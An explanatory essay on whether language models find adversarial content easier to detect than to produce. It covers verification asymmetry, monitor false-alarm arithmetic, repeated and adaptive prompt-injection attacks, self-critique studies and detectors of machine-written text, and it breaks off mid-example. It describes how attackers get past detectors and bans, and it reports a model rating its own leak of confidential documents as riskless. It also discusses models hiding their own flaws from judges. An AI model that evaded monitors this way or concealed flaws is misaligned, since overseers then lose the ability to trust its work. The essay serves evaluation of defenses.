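# Is recognizing adversarial content easier than producing it for language models?

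## The question, its terms and why an adversary matters

Large language models can write text and judge text written by others, and companies use them for both. A chatbot's developer may put a second, smaller model between the chatbot and its users to read each message and block the dangerous ones. A firm whose AI agent answers e-mail may have another model watch what the agent does. Both arrangements assume that recognizing a manipulative message, a lie or a piece of sabotage is so much easier than producing one that a cheap model can check the work of an expensive one.

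*Adversarial content* is text designed to mislead a reader or a model, or to make a model do something it should not. One type is the jailbreak, a prompt a user writes to get a model to give help it is meant to refuse. Another is the prompt injection, an instruction an attacker plants in material a model will read, such as a web page, to redirect the model. The *generator* is the person or model that produces the content. A *detector* is any system that labels content as adversarial or not, and a *monitor* is a detector that watches another model's inputs, reasoning, actions or outputs while that model works.

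### Three questions under one slogan

People who call detection easier than production may have any of three questions in mind.

1. *The same-model question.* Does one model detect adversarial content better than that same model produces it?
2. *The weaker-detector question.* Can a weaker model detect what a stronger one produces? The difference in general ability between the two is the *capability gap*.
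3. *The adaptive question.* Does the detector hold against an *adaptive attacker*, who sees how the defense responds and revises the next attempt?

Theory is encouraging on the same-model question. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) treats a language model as a scorer of answers. The score depends on the ratio of an answer's probability after training to its probability before training. The model counts as a verifier if correct answers outscore incorrect ones by some fixed margin. The paper proves that a model can meet this standard while its probability of writing a correct answer grows by no more than a constant factor. For instance, training might double a correct answer's probability from one in a billion to two in a billion and make every wrong answer slightly less likely. The scores would then separate right from wrong perfectly, but the model would still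 practically never write the correct answer. The paper's own example is the Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once.

A model can learn to check answers without learning to produce them, but how well it checks can depend on which model wrote the answers. *Variation in Verification* (2025) kept OpenAI's GPT-4o as the verifier and varied the strength of the models whose answers it filtered. Filtering helped most with weak to medium generators, where GPT-4o rejected a high share of the wrong answers and still accepted enough of the right ones. These generators were all trying to solve the problem, whereas an attacker tries to get a wrong answer accepted.

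### The case that checking is easier than making

The clearest support comes from puzzles. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, starts from sudoku and crosswords. A solver has to try many candidates against the rules, while anyone can check a finished grid in moments. Computer scientists formalize this idea with two classes of problems. P contains the problems a computer can solve quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe the reverse is false, meaning some problems are quick to check but slow to solve, though nobody has proved it.

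In 2022, Jan Leike, who then worked at OpenAI on alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), turned the idea into a principle for supervising AI. Leike argued in the essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that evaluation is easier than generation across many domains. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in, shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build, and employers can judge staff with far less effort than the job itself takes. If the principle also holds for research on AI safety, people can let AI systems do the research and spend their own time judging it.

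Leike's most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours, while its four reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. When two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject. That is only 14.5 percentage points above the 62.5% agreement expected if each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since both committees may miss the same flaw. Leike also reports that committees agreed 94% of the time on accepting the highest-rated papers, which is stronger evidence than the overall figure.

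Both writers acknowledge that this does not hold for every task. Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers more or less means adding them again, and that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Leike's exceptions come from cryptography and handwriting. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than determining whether some scrambled data hides a dog, and signing your own name is easier than judging whether a signature is genuine. When Leike repeated these exceptions in a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a listener pointed out that secret signing keys work in the opposite direction, since they are very hard to produce but everyone can verify them. The direction in these cases depends on who holds the secret, which matters here because the maker of a deceptive text also holds a secret, the location of the deception.

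### Wentworth's program that halts

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, attacked the general principle in a very short post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. The counterexample has three parts:

- *The property:* a program halts, which means that it eventually stops instead of running forever.
- *The generation task:* write a program that halts.
- *The verification task:* given a program, verify that it halts.

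Writing a program that halts is trivial, since one line that prints a word and ends will do. Verifying that a program halts is harder, because no general procedure can decide this for every program. Alan Turing proved this in 1936. Scientific American's *Why is Turing's halting problem unsolvable?* presents a proof by contradiction, which assumes that such a procedure exists, builds a program that uses it, and derives an absurdity.

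A common form of the proof assumes that a procedure H takes any program and any input and always determines correctly whether the program halts on that input. We can then write a program D that takes a program's text and runs H to check whether that program halts when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, it therefore loops if H outputs that D halts, and halts if H outputs that D loops. H is wrong in either case, which contradicts the assumption, so H cannot exist.

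Wentworth argued that the appeal to P and NP doesn't show that checking is easier than solving in general. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, so the comparison covers only problems where checking is already known to be easy. It leaves open whether detecting lies, manipulative prompts or flawed research belongs to that class.

The analogy also calls for caution because the quick check in NP requires a proposed solution, such as the filled grid or the route through the network. Whoever supplies the solution wants to convince the checker, and a false solution fails however clever its author. A detector reading an e-mail receives no comparable proof that the e-mail is honest, and the sender of a malicious e-mail wants to avoid detection.

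### The replies, and how far they go

Some of Wentworth's readers objected that his comparison is lopsided because it sets making one program against judging every program. A fair match for "decide which programs halt" would be "list all the programs that halt and confirm that the list is complete", which is also impossible. When the tasks are fairly matched, checking can still be easier than finding, even for undecidable problems. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, compares finding true statements about a program with checking supplied statements. It proves a version of Rice's theorem, which says that no general procedure can decide interesting facts about what programs do, for both tasks. It then makes precise the popular belief that finding is harder.

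The objection seems logically right, but it is a weak defense of detectors because security does have this asymmetry. An attacker needs only one item that works and can choose which, while the detector has to handle whatever arrives. A reader of the post offered a better example here than the halting problem. Anyone can multiply two large primes, but someone who sees only the product apparently has to factor it to confirm that it is a product of exactly two primes. The maker has the advantage even on a single ordinary number, and the example doesn't depend on paradoxes of self-reference.

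The most important reply in practice is that a checker can reject hard cases without settling them. If I ask for a program that halts and cannot follow the one I receive, I can reject it. I can also require a proof that the program halts, and reject the proof if it is too long to check. I can accept simple programs immediately, because a program with no loops and no calls to itself must halt. Most websites similarly do not let visitors post raw HTML, the code used to build web pages, because it is difficult to confirm that a given piece is harmless. They instead accept a restricted format in which harmful content is hard to write.

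I think this reply removes the halting example as a practical worry for any buyer who can be selective about programs. But it depends on two conditions that detectors of adversarial text often fail to meet: the honest party must be able to comply, and the detector must still be useful if it rejects whatever it cannot verify. A programmer can simplify a program and resubmit it, but someone who writes an ordinary web page has no idea that an AI agent will read it and cannot attach a proof that it contains no hidden instructions. A detector that rejects everything it cannot verify would therefore reject most of the harmless web. It would catch every attack but be useless, because the hard cases would produce false alarms instead of missed attacks, which is just as large a problem.

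The other condition is that the checker must recognize which cases are too hard to judge. A reader commenting on Wentworth's later essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) divided hard-to-check outputs into those that leave the reviewer unsure and those that leave the reviewer confident but wrong. The reviewer can reject the first kind, but a competent deceiver aims to produce the second.

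Wentworth's essay attributes the difficulty to the same cause. It argues against Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who, on Wentworth's reading, is more optimistic and thinks verifying solutions is generally easy. Wentworth thinks most household goods are bad in ways their buyers never notice, because buyers don't know what to look for, and expects people who delegate research to AI to be in the same position. Another participant in the discussion argued that making can be easier than checking because a maker can stay within the part of a subject they understand, while a checker has to deal with whatever others send.

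A third reply is that the detector can have help. Finding a bug in a large program is hard, but confirming one is easy once somebody has pointed to the line and the input that triggers it. Leike built a proposal on this in the 2023 talk: one model writes the code, a second model points out possible bugs, and a person checks the second model's claims. This helps the defense because a confirmed bug proves that the code is bad, but an empty list proves only that the second model found none. One of Wentworth's readers made the point with a plan that might carry a hidden message: showing somebody the plan does little to establish that no message is there, even when there is none. The second model also has to find the flaw unaided, so the original question applies to it too.

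Another argument draws on ordinary life, where reviewing papers is easier than writing them and investigators catch fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it. Wentworth answered that this is true only because nobody expects reviewers or investigators to catch everything, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing an error carried the death penalty. The reply was that nobody would dare to write papers on those terms either, and that delegation requires only a meaningful chance of catching the fraud. The disagreement has thus moved from computability to how many misses the defender can tolerate and what happens to the attacker after a failure.

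### What an adversary changes

Suppose a detector correctly labels 99% of a large collection of messages. If the senders know nothing about the detector, its users can expect an error rate of about 1% on the next batch too. But an attacker looks for messages that the detector mislabels, and after finding one can send it again or send variations on it. To be safe, the detector would have to correctly label every input an attacker could choose, including kinds that no one has written yet, and average accuracy does not measure whether it can.

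Leike accepted this in the 2022 essay, warning that adversarial inputs may be a lot harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. For example, programs that play the board game Go better than any human lose to simple exploits. Someone who controls only the randomness in a model's training can plant a hidden weakness, and a reviewer who has never heard of this would miss it when reading the training code. Leike added that reviewers cannot simply run code they suspect contains a trap, and that rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding the flaw. Leike came close to giving up the principle for adversarial inputs, but left open the possibility that even these are easier to evaluate than to generate.

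The adversary also does not have to be a person or intend anything. In a discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, which also proposes handing alignment research to AI, a critic argued that selecting research that looks promising to human reviewers also selects research that fools them. This is a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good one once people optimize for it. Rewarding a model for outputs that pass a detector likewise favors outputs that fool the detector. In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, Leike, by then at Anthropic, was more hopeful about alignment than before, but his hope depended on people still being able to read and understand what the models produce. Once they cannot, many current methods will no longer work in the same way.

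### Measuring a detector when attacks are rare

If no detector of open-ended text can be perfect, users need to know how often a detector is wrong. The *true positive rate* is the share of adversarial items that the detector flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags. Most detectors score each item and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless items, so an operator can adjust it to trade one rate against the other.

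Researchers often use the AUROC to get one number that does not depend on the threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a random adversarial item gets a higher score than a random harmless one. For example, if two attacks score 0.9 and 0.6 and three harmless messages score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of an attack and a harmless message, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

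The share of alarms that are real depends on the *base rate*, the share of all items that are attacks, so an operator can't work it out from the AUROC or the true and false positive rates alone. For example, a service might handle 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are attacks, and use a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
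| Attacks | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless exchanges | 999,900 | about 1,000 |

Of about 1,095 alarms, 95 are real, so the *precision* (the share of alarms that are real) is 8.7%. At five minutes per alarm, a reviewer would spend about 91 hours to find the 95 attacks.

Raising the true positive rate to 100% would increase the precision only to 9.1%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would increase it to nearly 49%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argues that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is also the limiting factor in the performance of systems that watch computer networks for break-ins.

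In general, if p is the base rate,

precision = (p × true positive rate) / (p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate).

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, applied this formula to detectors that read the record of an AI agent's actions for signs that an attacker has taken control. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision at the threshold they had fixed in training was 0.076, or 12.2 false alarms for every true one. By the same formula, the same detector at that threshold would reach a precision of about 80% on a test set in which half of the sessions were attacks. Test sets with so many attacks are common. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples in test sets that mixed them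 with normal behavior. The precision of 0.076 also varied between 0.039 and 0.117 as they changed the share of harmless sessions that resembled attacks.

Operators can make each alarm more likely to be correct by choosing where to run the detector. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends checks at high-value decision points, where attacks make up a larger share of the content being checked. It also ties the tolerable number of false alarms to the response an alarm triggers. Calling a customer back before a large transfer is a mild response, so a bank can tolerate far more mistaken callbacks than mistaken blocks on routine calls.

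### Repeated attempts

A true positive rate describes a single attempt, but attackers can often make many. Suppose a detector catches each attempt with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, and getting caught has no consequences for the attacker. The chance that the detector catches all of 50 attempts is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the attacker has about a 92% chance of getting through at least once. If the operator uses the same detector but permanently bans the attacker at the first catch, the attacker has to succeed on the first attempt, and the chance of getting through falls to 5%.

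Assuming that attempts are independent overstates the attacker's chances, at least where someone has measured them. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan of the model, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The test measured the model's own resistance to prompt injection, not a separate detector's performance, but the same arithmetic applies. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time.

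| Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

Presumably some of the model's weak points can be exploited quickly and others hardly at all, so a failed attempt is evidence that the next will fail too. Even so, a hundred attempts raised the success rate more than thirteenfold.

In practice, a banned user may return under another name, and with 14 accounts the attacker's chance in the example is back above one half. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, therefore pair bans with identity checks in their design for a hypothetical developer. They propose that a separate team measure how long it takes to get around those checks, and that the developer add this time to its estimate of the effort an attack takes. Under their scheme, repeated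 suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then to a warning, and only then to a ban.

The reason for such patience is the base rate. If an innocent customer sends 1,000 messages, the detector has a false positive rate of 0.1%, and false alarms are independent, the customer has a 63% chance of setting off at least one. Banning at the first alarm would drive away most of the heaviest users. Banning at the third lowers this customer's risk to 8%, but raises the attacker's chance from 5% to 14%. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a paper on network security, addresses the same dilemma. It describes acting on every signal as costly and ignoring the signals as making the system useless, and analyzes policies that wait before responding. All of this assumes that the attacker has an account to lose, which someone who plants instructions on public web pages does not.

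### Static tests and adaptive attackers

The arithmetic so far covers an attacker who tries repeatedly without learning, but an adaptive attacker also learns. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the contrast for prompt injection. A static attacker writes the injection beforehand and never queries the target, while an adaptive attacker observes the deployed agent's end-to-end behavior and revises the injection step by step. A *static test* uses a set of attacks that does not change in response to the defense.

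He and colleagues ran both kinds of attack against seven existing defenses and an undefended model, and used the most successful attack of each kind in each case. On one small open model, Qwen3-4B, the average success rate rose from 21.7% under static attacks to 41.8% under adaptive ones. Across two models, the average rise was 15.8 percentage points. Part of that rise may come from the choice of test cases. The team ran the static attacks on 420 cases, but adaptive attacks take a lot of resources, so it ran those on only 40 cases from a subset it describes as vulnerable.

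Static tests overstate some defenses more than others, so a buyer can't rely on them to pick the best one. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) compared two simple defenses on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. One reminds the model of its safety obligations, and the other, spotlighting, asks the model to treat part of its prompt as data, not instructions. Fixed jailbreak prompts succeeded 8.0% of the time against the reminder and 7.0% against spotlighting, a difference well within chance. An adaptive attacker succeeded 16.3% of the time against the reminder and 31.3% against spotlighting, so a buyer using the static results could easily have chosen the defense that failed about twice as often.

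Wei's essay suggests why detectors look better than they are when tested on a fixed set of attacks. Checking is easier when someone has prepared for it. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and good test cases let a reviewer check code without reading it. A collection of known attacks helps a detector in much the same way, but only while attackers keep to those attacks. Evaluators rarely test what happens when attackers try something else. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations, and only one, of a detector called Praetor, included adaptive attackers.

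## Models that find flaws in their own answers

Having one model both write and judge answers is the simplest test of the same-model question, because neither role has a stronger model and nobody is trying to fool the judge. The *generation–discrimination gap* is the difference between how well a model produces good answers and how well it tells good answers from bad ones. OpenAI researchers, including Leike, developed a way to measure it in 2022.

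### One model in every role

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, studied summaries that cover one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Hired labelers wrote more than 6,000 requests and summaries of this kind for short stories, Wikipedia entries and web articles. In one example, a narrator describes a quiet king and ends by thanking "king Steve. Minecraft Steve". The summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting is a video game.

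The team then trained each model on human examples of several tasks at once. Each model learned to write summaries, judge with a yes or no whether a summary has any flaw, write critiques that name a flaw, rate critiques, and revise summaries.

A separate judge might miss an error simply because it had learned less than the writer, so one model is trained to write, judge and critique answers. Any knowledge it uses to write answers is then in principle also available for judging and critiquing them. If the model still does better in one role than in another, the cause must lie in the tasks or in how well it uses what it has learned.

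### Measuring the gap

Saunders and colleagues express all three abilities as the quality of the answer a user ends up with, which puts them on one scale.

- *G (generation)* is the average quality of a single sampled answer.
- *D (discrimination)* is the quality of the answer the model's own judgment picks. The model writes N answers to the same question, scores each for how likely it is to contain a flaw, and keeps the one with the best score.
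- *C (critique)* is the quality of the answer its written critiques pick. The model writes a critique of each of the N answers, a person decides whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the answer with the least serious flaw wins.

The GD gap is D minus G, the GC gap is C minus G, and the CD gap is D minus C. The main results use N = 2.

Suppose a model writes a flawless summary 60% of the time, and it writes two summaries for each of 100 requests. On average, both are flawless in 36 cases, both are flawed in 16, and exactly one is flawless in 48. Choosing between the two summaries matters only in those 48 cases.

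| Who picks | Flawless summary picked in the 48 mixed pairs | Flawless summaries per 100 requests | Difference from G |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin flip (equal to G) | 24 | 60 | 0 |
| The model's yes-or-no judgment (D) | 36 | 72 | +12 |
| The model's critiques (C) | 30 | 66 | +6 |

The CD gap is 72 minus 66, or 6 points, so the model can detect some flaws that it doesn't explain in its critiques. Now suppose the model tends to choose confident prose and picks the flawless summary in only 18 of the mixed pairs. D falls to 54 and the GD gap becomes −6, so users would do better to take the first summary they get.

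A positive GD gap therefore shows only that the model picks the better answer more often than chance when one answer is good and the other is bad. A perfect judge would score only 84 in this example, because 16 pairs contain no flawless summary.

### What the 2022 study found

Labelers who saw eight model-written critiques of a summary found about 50% more flaws than labelers who worked alone. The improvement held for summaries by the model, for honest summaries by people, and for summaries that people had written to mislead. Each misleading summary contained a flaw that its writer had tried to make hard to spot. Labelers found that flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it. The writers of the misleading summaries considered 71% of the labelers' critiques valid when the labelers had help and 73% when they did not, so the labelers were not simply accepting whatever the model suggested.

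Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticize. Labelers found nothing wrong with fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries, but with more than 30% of the best models'. Yet the larger models still produced helpful critiques for a larger share of their own flawed summaries, so their ability to critique grew faster than their ability to write summaries that resist criticism. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think this trend is fundamental. They had trained the models only to imitate human examples, and they did not know whether the trend would hold under reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well.

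Discrimination (D) and critique (C) both scored above generation (G) on every task that the models could do at all. But on summaries, critiques trailed yes-or-no judgments by about the same margin at every model size, and the synthetic tasks showed no consistent trend with size either. Larger models therefore came no closer to explaining every flaw they could detect. Some of the margin on summaries may have little to do with understanding, because a judge can learn to recognize the writing style of a labeler whose summaries are often flawed.

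On two synthetic tasks, adding two six-digit numbers and answering reading-comprehension questions from RACE, the CD gap was negative. This means that critiques picked better answers than yes-or-no judgments did, not that checking an answer is harder than producing one. Critiques have an advantage here because they go to a checker that has the right answer. The model can guess at a flaw, such as "the digit at index 6 should be 4", and the checker will reject a wrong guess, whereas yes-or-no judgments get no such help.

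### Which tasks show a gap in newer models

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems. Their measure, *verifier gain*, is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. This amounts to a GD gap with no limit on N, where the model keeps writing answers until the judge accepts one.

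Gains were largest on sudoku, logic formulas, and school and competition mathematics. They were smaller on tests of common sense, science and social science, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Lu and colleagues also count matrix multiplication among the tasks with no shortcut for checking.

When models judged their own answers, the gains were small on every task. The strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, gained almost nothing. One benign explanation is that these models already check their work while they write, so G already includes much of the benefit of D and the gap shrinks. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families.

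The other explanation is more worrying for anyone who wants a model to monitor itself. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers written by themselves or by a model from the same family, and training for reasoning made this worse. But they were better than other models at judging answers from unrelated families. In general, the more a wrong answer resembled the judge's own solutions, the more likely the judge was to accept it.

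To control what models had learned, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on sentences stating invented facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. After further training on unrelated material, their ability to produce the facts collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly.

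Davidson and colleagues saw the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 when they asked about real events. For a basketball game from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. It accepted the true score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. Suppose Alice proposes the true score and Bob a false one, and the model judges each separately:

- It backs only Alice 0.80 × 0.88 = 70% of the time.
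- It backs only Bob 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4% of the time.
- It accepts both about 10% of the time and neither about 18% of the time.

The gap between producing an answer and confirming it depended on how much had been written about a fact. For facts with little coverage, such as old lottery numbers, the models could do neither. For facts with a lot of coverage, such as recent stock-market closing prices, they could do both, and the gap closed. More reasoning did not close the gap for other facts.

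These results conflict less with those of Lu and colleagues than they seem to. Many of the knowledge tests in the earlier study are multiple choice, so answering them already means recognizing the right option. Davidson and colleagues also supplied the false answers in their study, whereas a model that checks its own work faces the wrong answers it found most plausible.

For proofs in ordinary language, a gap between models' ability to check answers and their ability to write them appeared only after training. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained only to reach correct final answers often declared invalid proofs valid, even when the errors were obvious. A model that wrote and assessed a proof in the same response tended to call it correct, although a separately trained verifier easily found the flaws. The team then based about a quarter of the model's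 reward on the accuracy of this self-assessment, so that admitting an error earned more reward than denying it. When the final model could not fully solve a problem, it typically identified the real flaws in its own proof.

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) found that untrained checkers often fail in two ways, and they saw both failures in every model they examined. Sometimes a checker repeated the flawed step and approved it. Other times it filled a gap in the argument with its own reasoning and passed the proof as if the proof's author had supplied that reasoning. Because of this second failure, skill at writing proofs can make a model worse at checking them.

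Better prompts recovered much of the missing ability. For nearly all of 140 flawed proofs, at least one of 12 specialized prompts led the open model GPT-OSS-120B to find the real error. But individual prompts also led it to reject up to 37% of correct proofs. To reduce these false alarms, Naik and colleagues had to run a second search, for a combination of prompts whose verdicts are combined by vote.

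Training a model either to generate answers or to check them does not reliably improve the other ability. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models that learned only to generate better answers did not become correspondingly better at checking them. However, models that learned only to check their own answers became about as good at solving problems as those trained to solve them. This improvement was not guaranteed, since the theorem in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* shows that a model can have one ability without the other.

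### Errors that a model misses because they are its own

A model may miss its own error because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it, or because it treats its own text differently. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these causes by planting each error once in the user's message and once in the model's own unfinished response. The *blind spot* is the proportional drop in the rate of correct final answers when the error moves from the user's message to the model's response. For example, a model that recovers from 80 of 100 errors in the user's message but only 28 of the same errors in its own response has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65%.

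Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, so the models could correct themselves but were not doing so. Tsui traced this to training data. Typical collections of example answers contain almost no cases of someone making a mistake and then fixing it. Data for reasoning models contains many, and those models had little or no blind spot.

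The 64.5% figure comes from planted errors, so it is little evidence of how often models miss their real ones. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have missed some of the rest because they lacked the relevant knowledge, which changing the presentation can't fix.

Reasoning does not remove every form of the problem. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write code and then rate whether it was correct. When GPT-5 rated its own code in a fresh conversation, its scores separated working from failing code with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when GPT-5 rated the code in a later turn of the conversation where it wrote it, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in one response. The drop came mainly from inflated ratings of failing code. Giving a model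 more room to reason did not consistently help.

Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. The bias depended on the code appearing in the conversation as the model's own earlier output, and on the model really having written it. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code in the same formats, it stayed at 0.99. A developer who tests a self-monitor on another model's work would therefore miss the problem. The bias can also hide problems more serious than a bad patch. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Moving the material to a new conversation is an easy remedy for this bias, though it cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks.

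The pattern also appears in models that reason about sound. *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared how well six models found errors in their own reasoning and in other models' reasoning. Four did worse on their own, and the two best critics of the six had the largest deficits. This evidence is weaker than that of Tsui or Khullar and colleagues, who held the text fixed. A strong model's errors may be subtler than a weak model's, and so harder for any critic to find.

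### From honest mistakes to deliberate deception

Nearly all of these experiments concern mistakes that nobody deliberately made hard to notice. In the invented example, the judge picked the flawless summary in 36 of 48 mixed pairs and the flawed one in 12. A writer who learned what those 12 flaws had in common could make only that kind of flaw on purpose. The judge would then pick the flawless summary less than half the time, and the GD gap would turn negative even though the judge had not changed.

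Davidson and colleagues give a mild example. They asked models whether a given song had held a given place in the American pop charts in a given week. When the correct answer was no, the models were less likely to reject a song that had held that place the week before or after than a random song from the top ten. Models' measured ability to verify therefore depends on how the falsehoods are chosen, and a deceiver would choose ones close to the truth.

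If a model may be deceptive, a self-check also has to measure whether it reports the flaws it recognizes. A model that makes an honest mistake either lacks the relevant knowledge or fails to use it. A model that deceives on purpose has the knowledge, so it should recognize its lies more easily than its mistakes. Joint training gives the writer and the judge the same knowledge, but it would also give them the same aims, so a model that hides a flaw as a writer may hide it again as a judge. None of the experiments above gave a model a reason to protect its own deception, so they test whether a model can find its flaws but not whether it would disclose them.

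Training against a judge can also favor answers that fool it, even if the model doesn't intend to. In a discussion they label highly speculative, Saunders and colleagues suggest this could happen when a model can write better answers than its critiques can defend. If the critiques cannot explain why a worse answer is worse, training against them does not discourage that answer. Shao and colleagues had a related problem with their verifier, which could get full reward by giving a flawed proof the correct low score while reporting flaws that did not exist. They trained a second checker to confirm that the reported flaws were real.

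The misleading summaries from 2022 remain the most direct evidence here on deliberate deception, but they support only a modest claim. Labelers found a larger share of the hidden flaws when they had the model's critiques, though they still missed 55% of them. People had written the summaries to mislead human readers, and the experiment didn't let them revise a summary after seeing which flaws the model caught.

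## Small models that detect machine-written text

Unlike a model that critiques its own answers, a detector of machine-written text may not need to understand the subject. Around 2023, some of the best detectors were very small models. Machine-written text becomes adversarial when someone passes it off as a person's news report, product review or scientific abstract.

### A fake-news generator that detects its own articles

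*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced Grover, a language model that writes a news article to fit a given headline, outlet and date. Human raters scored its rewrites of propaganda as more trustworthy than the originals, with an average of 2.42 out of 3 compared with 2.19.

To turn Grover into a detector, the team took a copy from slightly earlier in its training and trained it further on 5,000 articles by Grover and 5,000 by people. According to the paper's summary, this detector was 92% accurate, compared with 73% for the best existing ones. The detailed results below show how much accuracy depended on model size, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). GPT-2 and BERT are general-purpose language models from the same period, and random guessing would be 50% accurate.

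| Detector | Text from Grover, 1.5 billion | Text from Grover, 355 million | Text from Grover, 124 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover, 1.5 billion | 91.6% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Grover, 355 million | 79.5% | 91.0% | 98.7% |
| Grover, 124 million | 71.3% | 79.4% | 90.0% |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 70.1% | 77.2% | 88.0% |
| BERT, 340 million | 68.0% | 78.9% | 93.7% |

When generator and detector were the same size, Grover's accuracy was about 90%. Accuracy rose above 98% with a larger detector and fell below 81% with a larger generator. Size also explains part of Grover's lead over the other detectors, none of which had more than 355 million parameters. Against the largest generator, Grover was about nine percentage points more accurate than GPT-2 of the same size.

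Zellers and colleagues attribute the rest to traces left by the way a model picks words. Grover was trained only on human text, so when it continues its own text by picking each word at random according to its probabilities, small oddities accumulate, and the article drifts further from human language as it gets longer. The usual remedy is to restrict the model to the most probable words, such as those that together make up 90% of the probability. But people also use improbable words. If each word a person writes has an independent 90% chance of falling in the permitted group, the chance that all the words in a 50-word passage do is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. A long text with no improbable words was therefore probably written by a machine. Another Grover model is well suited to detecting this because it ranks words in nearly the same way as the generator.

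In these results a capability gap hurts the detector. Four years later, a different kind of test seemed to show the opposite.

### The likelihood-curvature test

Grover needed training on thousands of labeled examples. *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues, 2023) studies a test that requires no such training and no knowledge of which model wrote the text. The test comes from DetectGPT, a detector published earlier that year.

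The test relies on the fact that a language model can assign a probability to any text, by multiplying the probabilities it gives to each successive word. The logarithm of this product is the text's *log-likelihood*. It is negative, and closer to zero for more probable texts. A generator favors words it considers probable, so changing a few words of its text usually makes the text less probable. People choose words for other reasons, so changes to their text have a weaker effect. The test has four steps:

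1. The detector model computes the log-likelihood of the text.
2. A second model blanks out about 15% of the words and fills the gaps with its own choices. It does this *k* times, which gives *k* slightly altered copies.
3. The detector model computes the log-likelihood of each copy.
4. The difference between the text's log-likelihood and the copies' average is the score, and a text whose score exceeds a threshold counts as machine-written.

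As a formula, with x for the text and x₁ to xₖ for the altered copies,

d(x) = log p(x) − (1/k) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(xₖ)].

Researchers call d the *curvature*, because a high value means that the text sits on a peak of probability and its neighbors lie lower down. Here is an invented example with three copies of each text:

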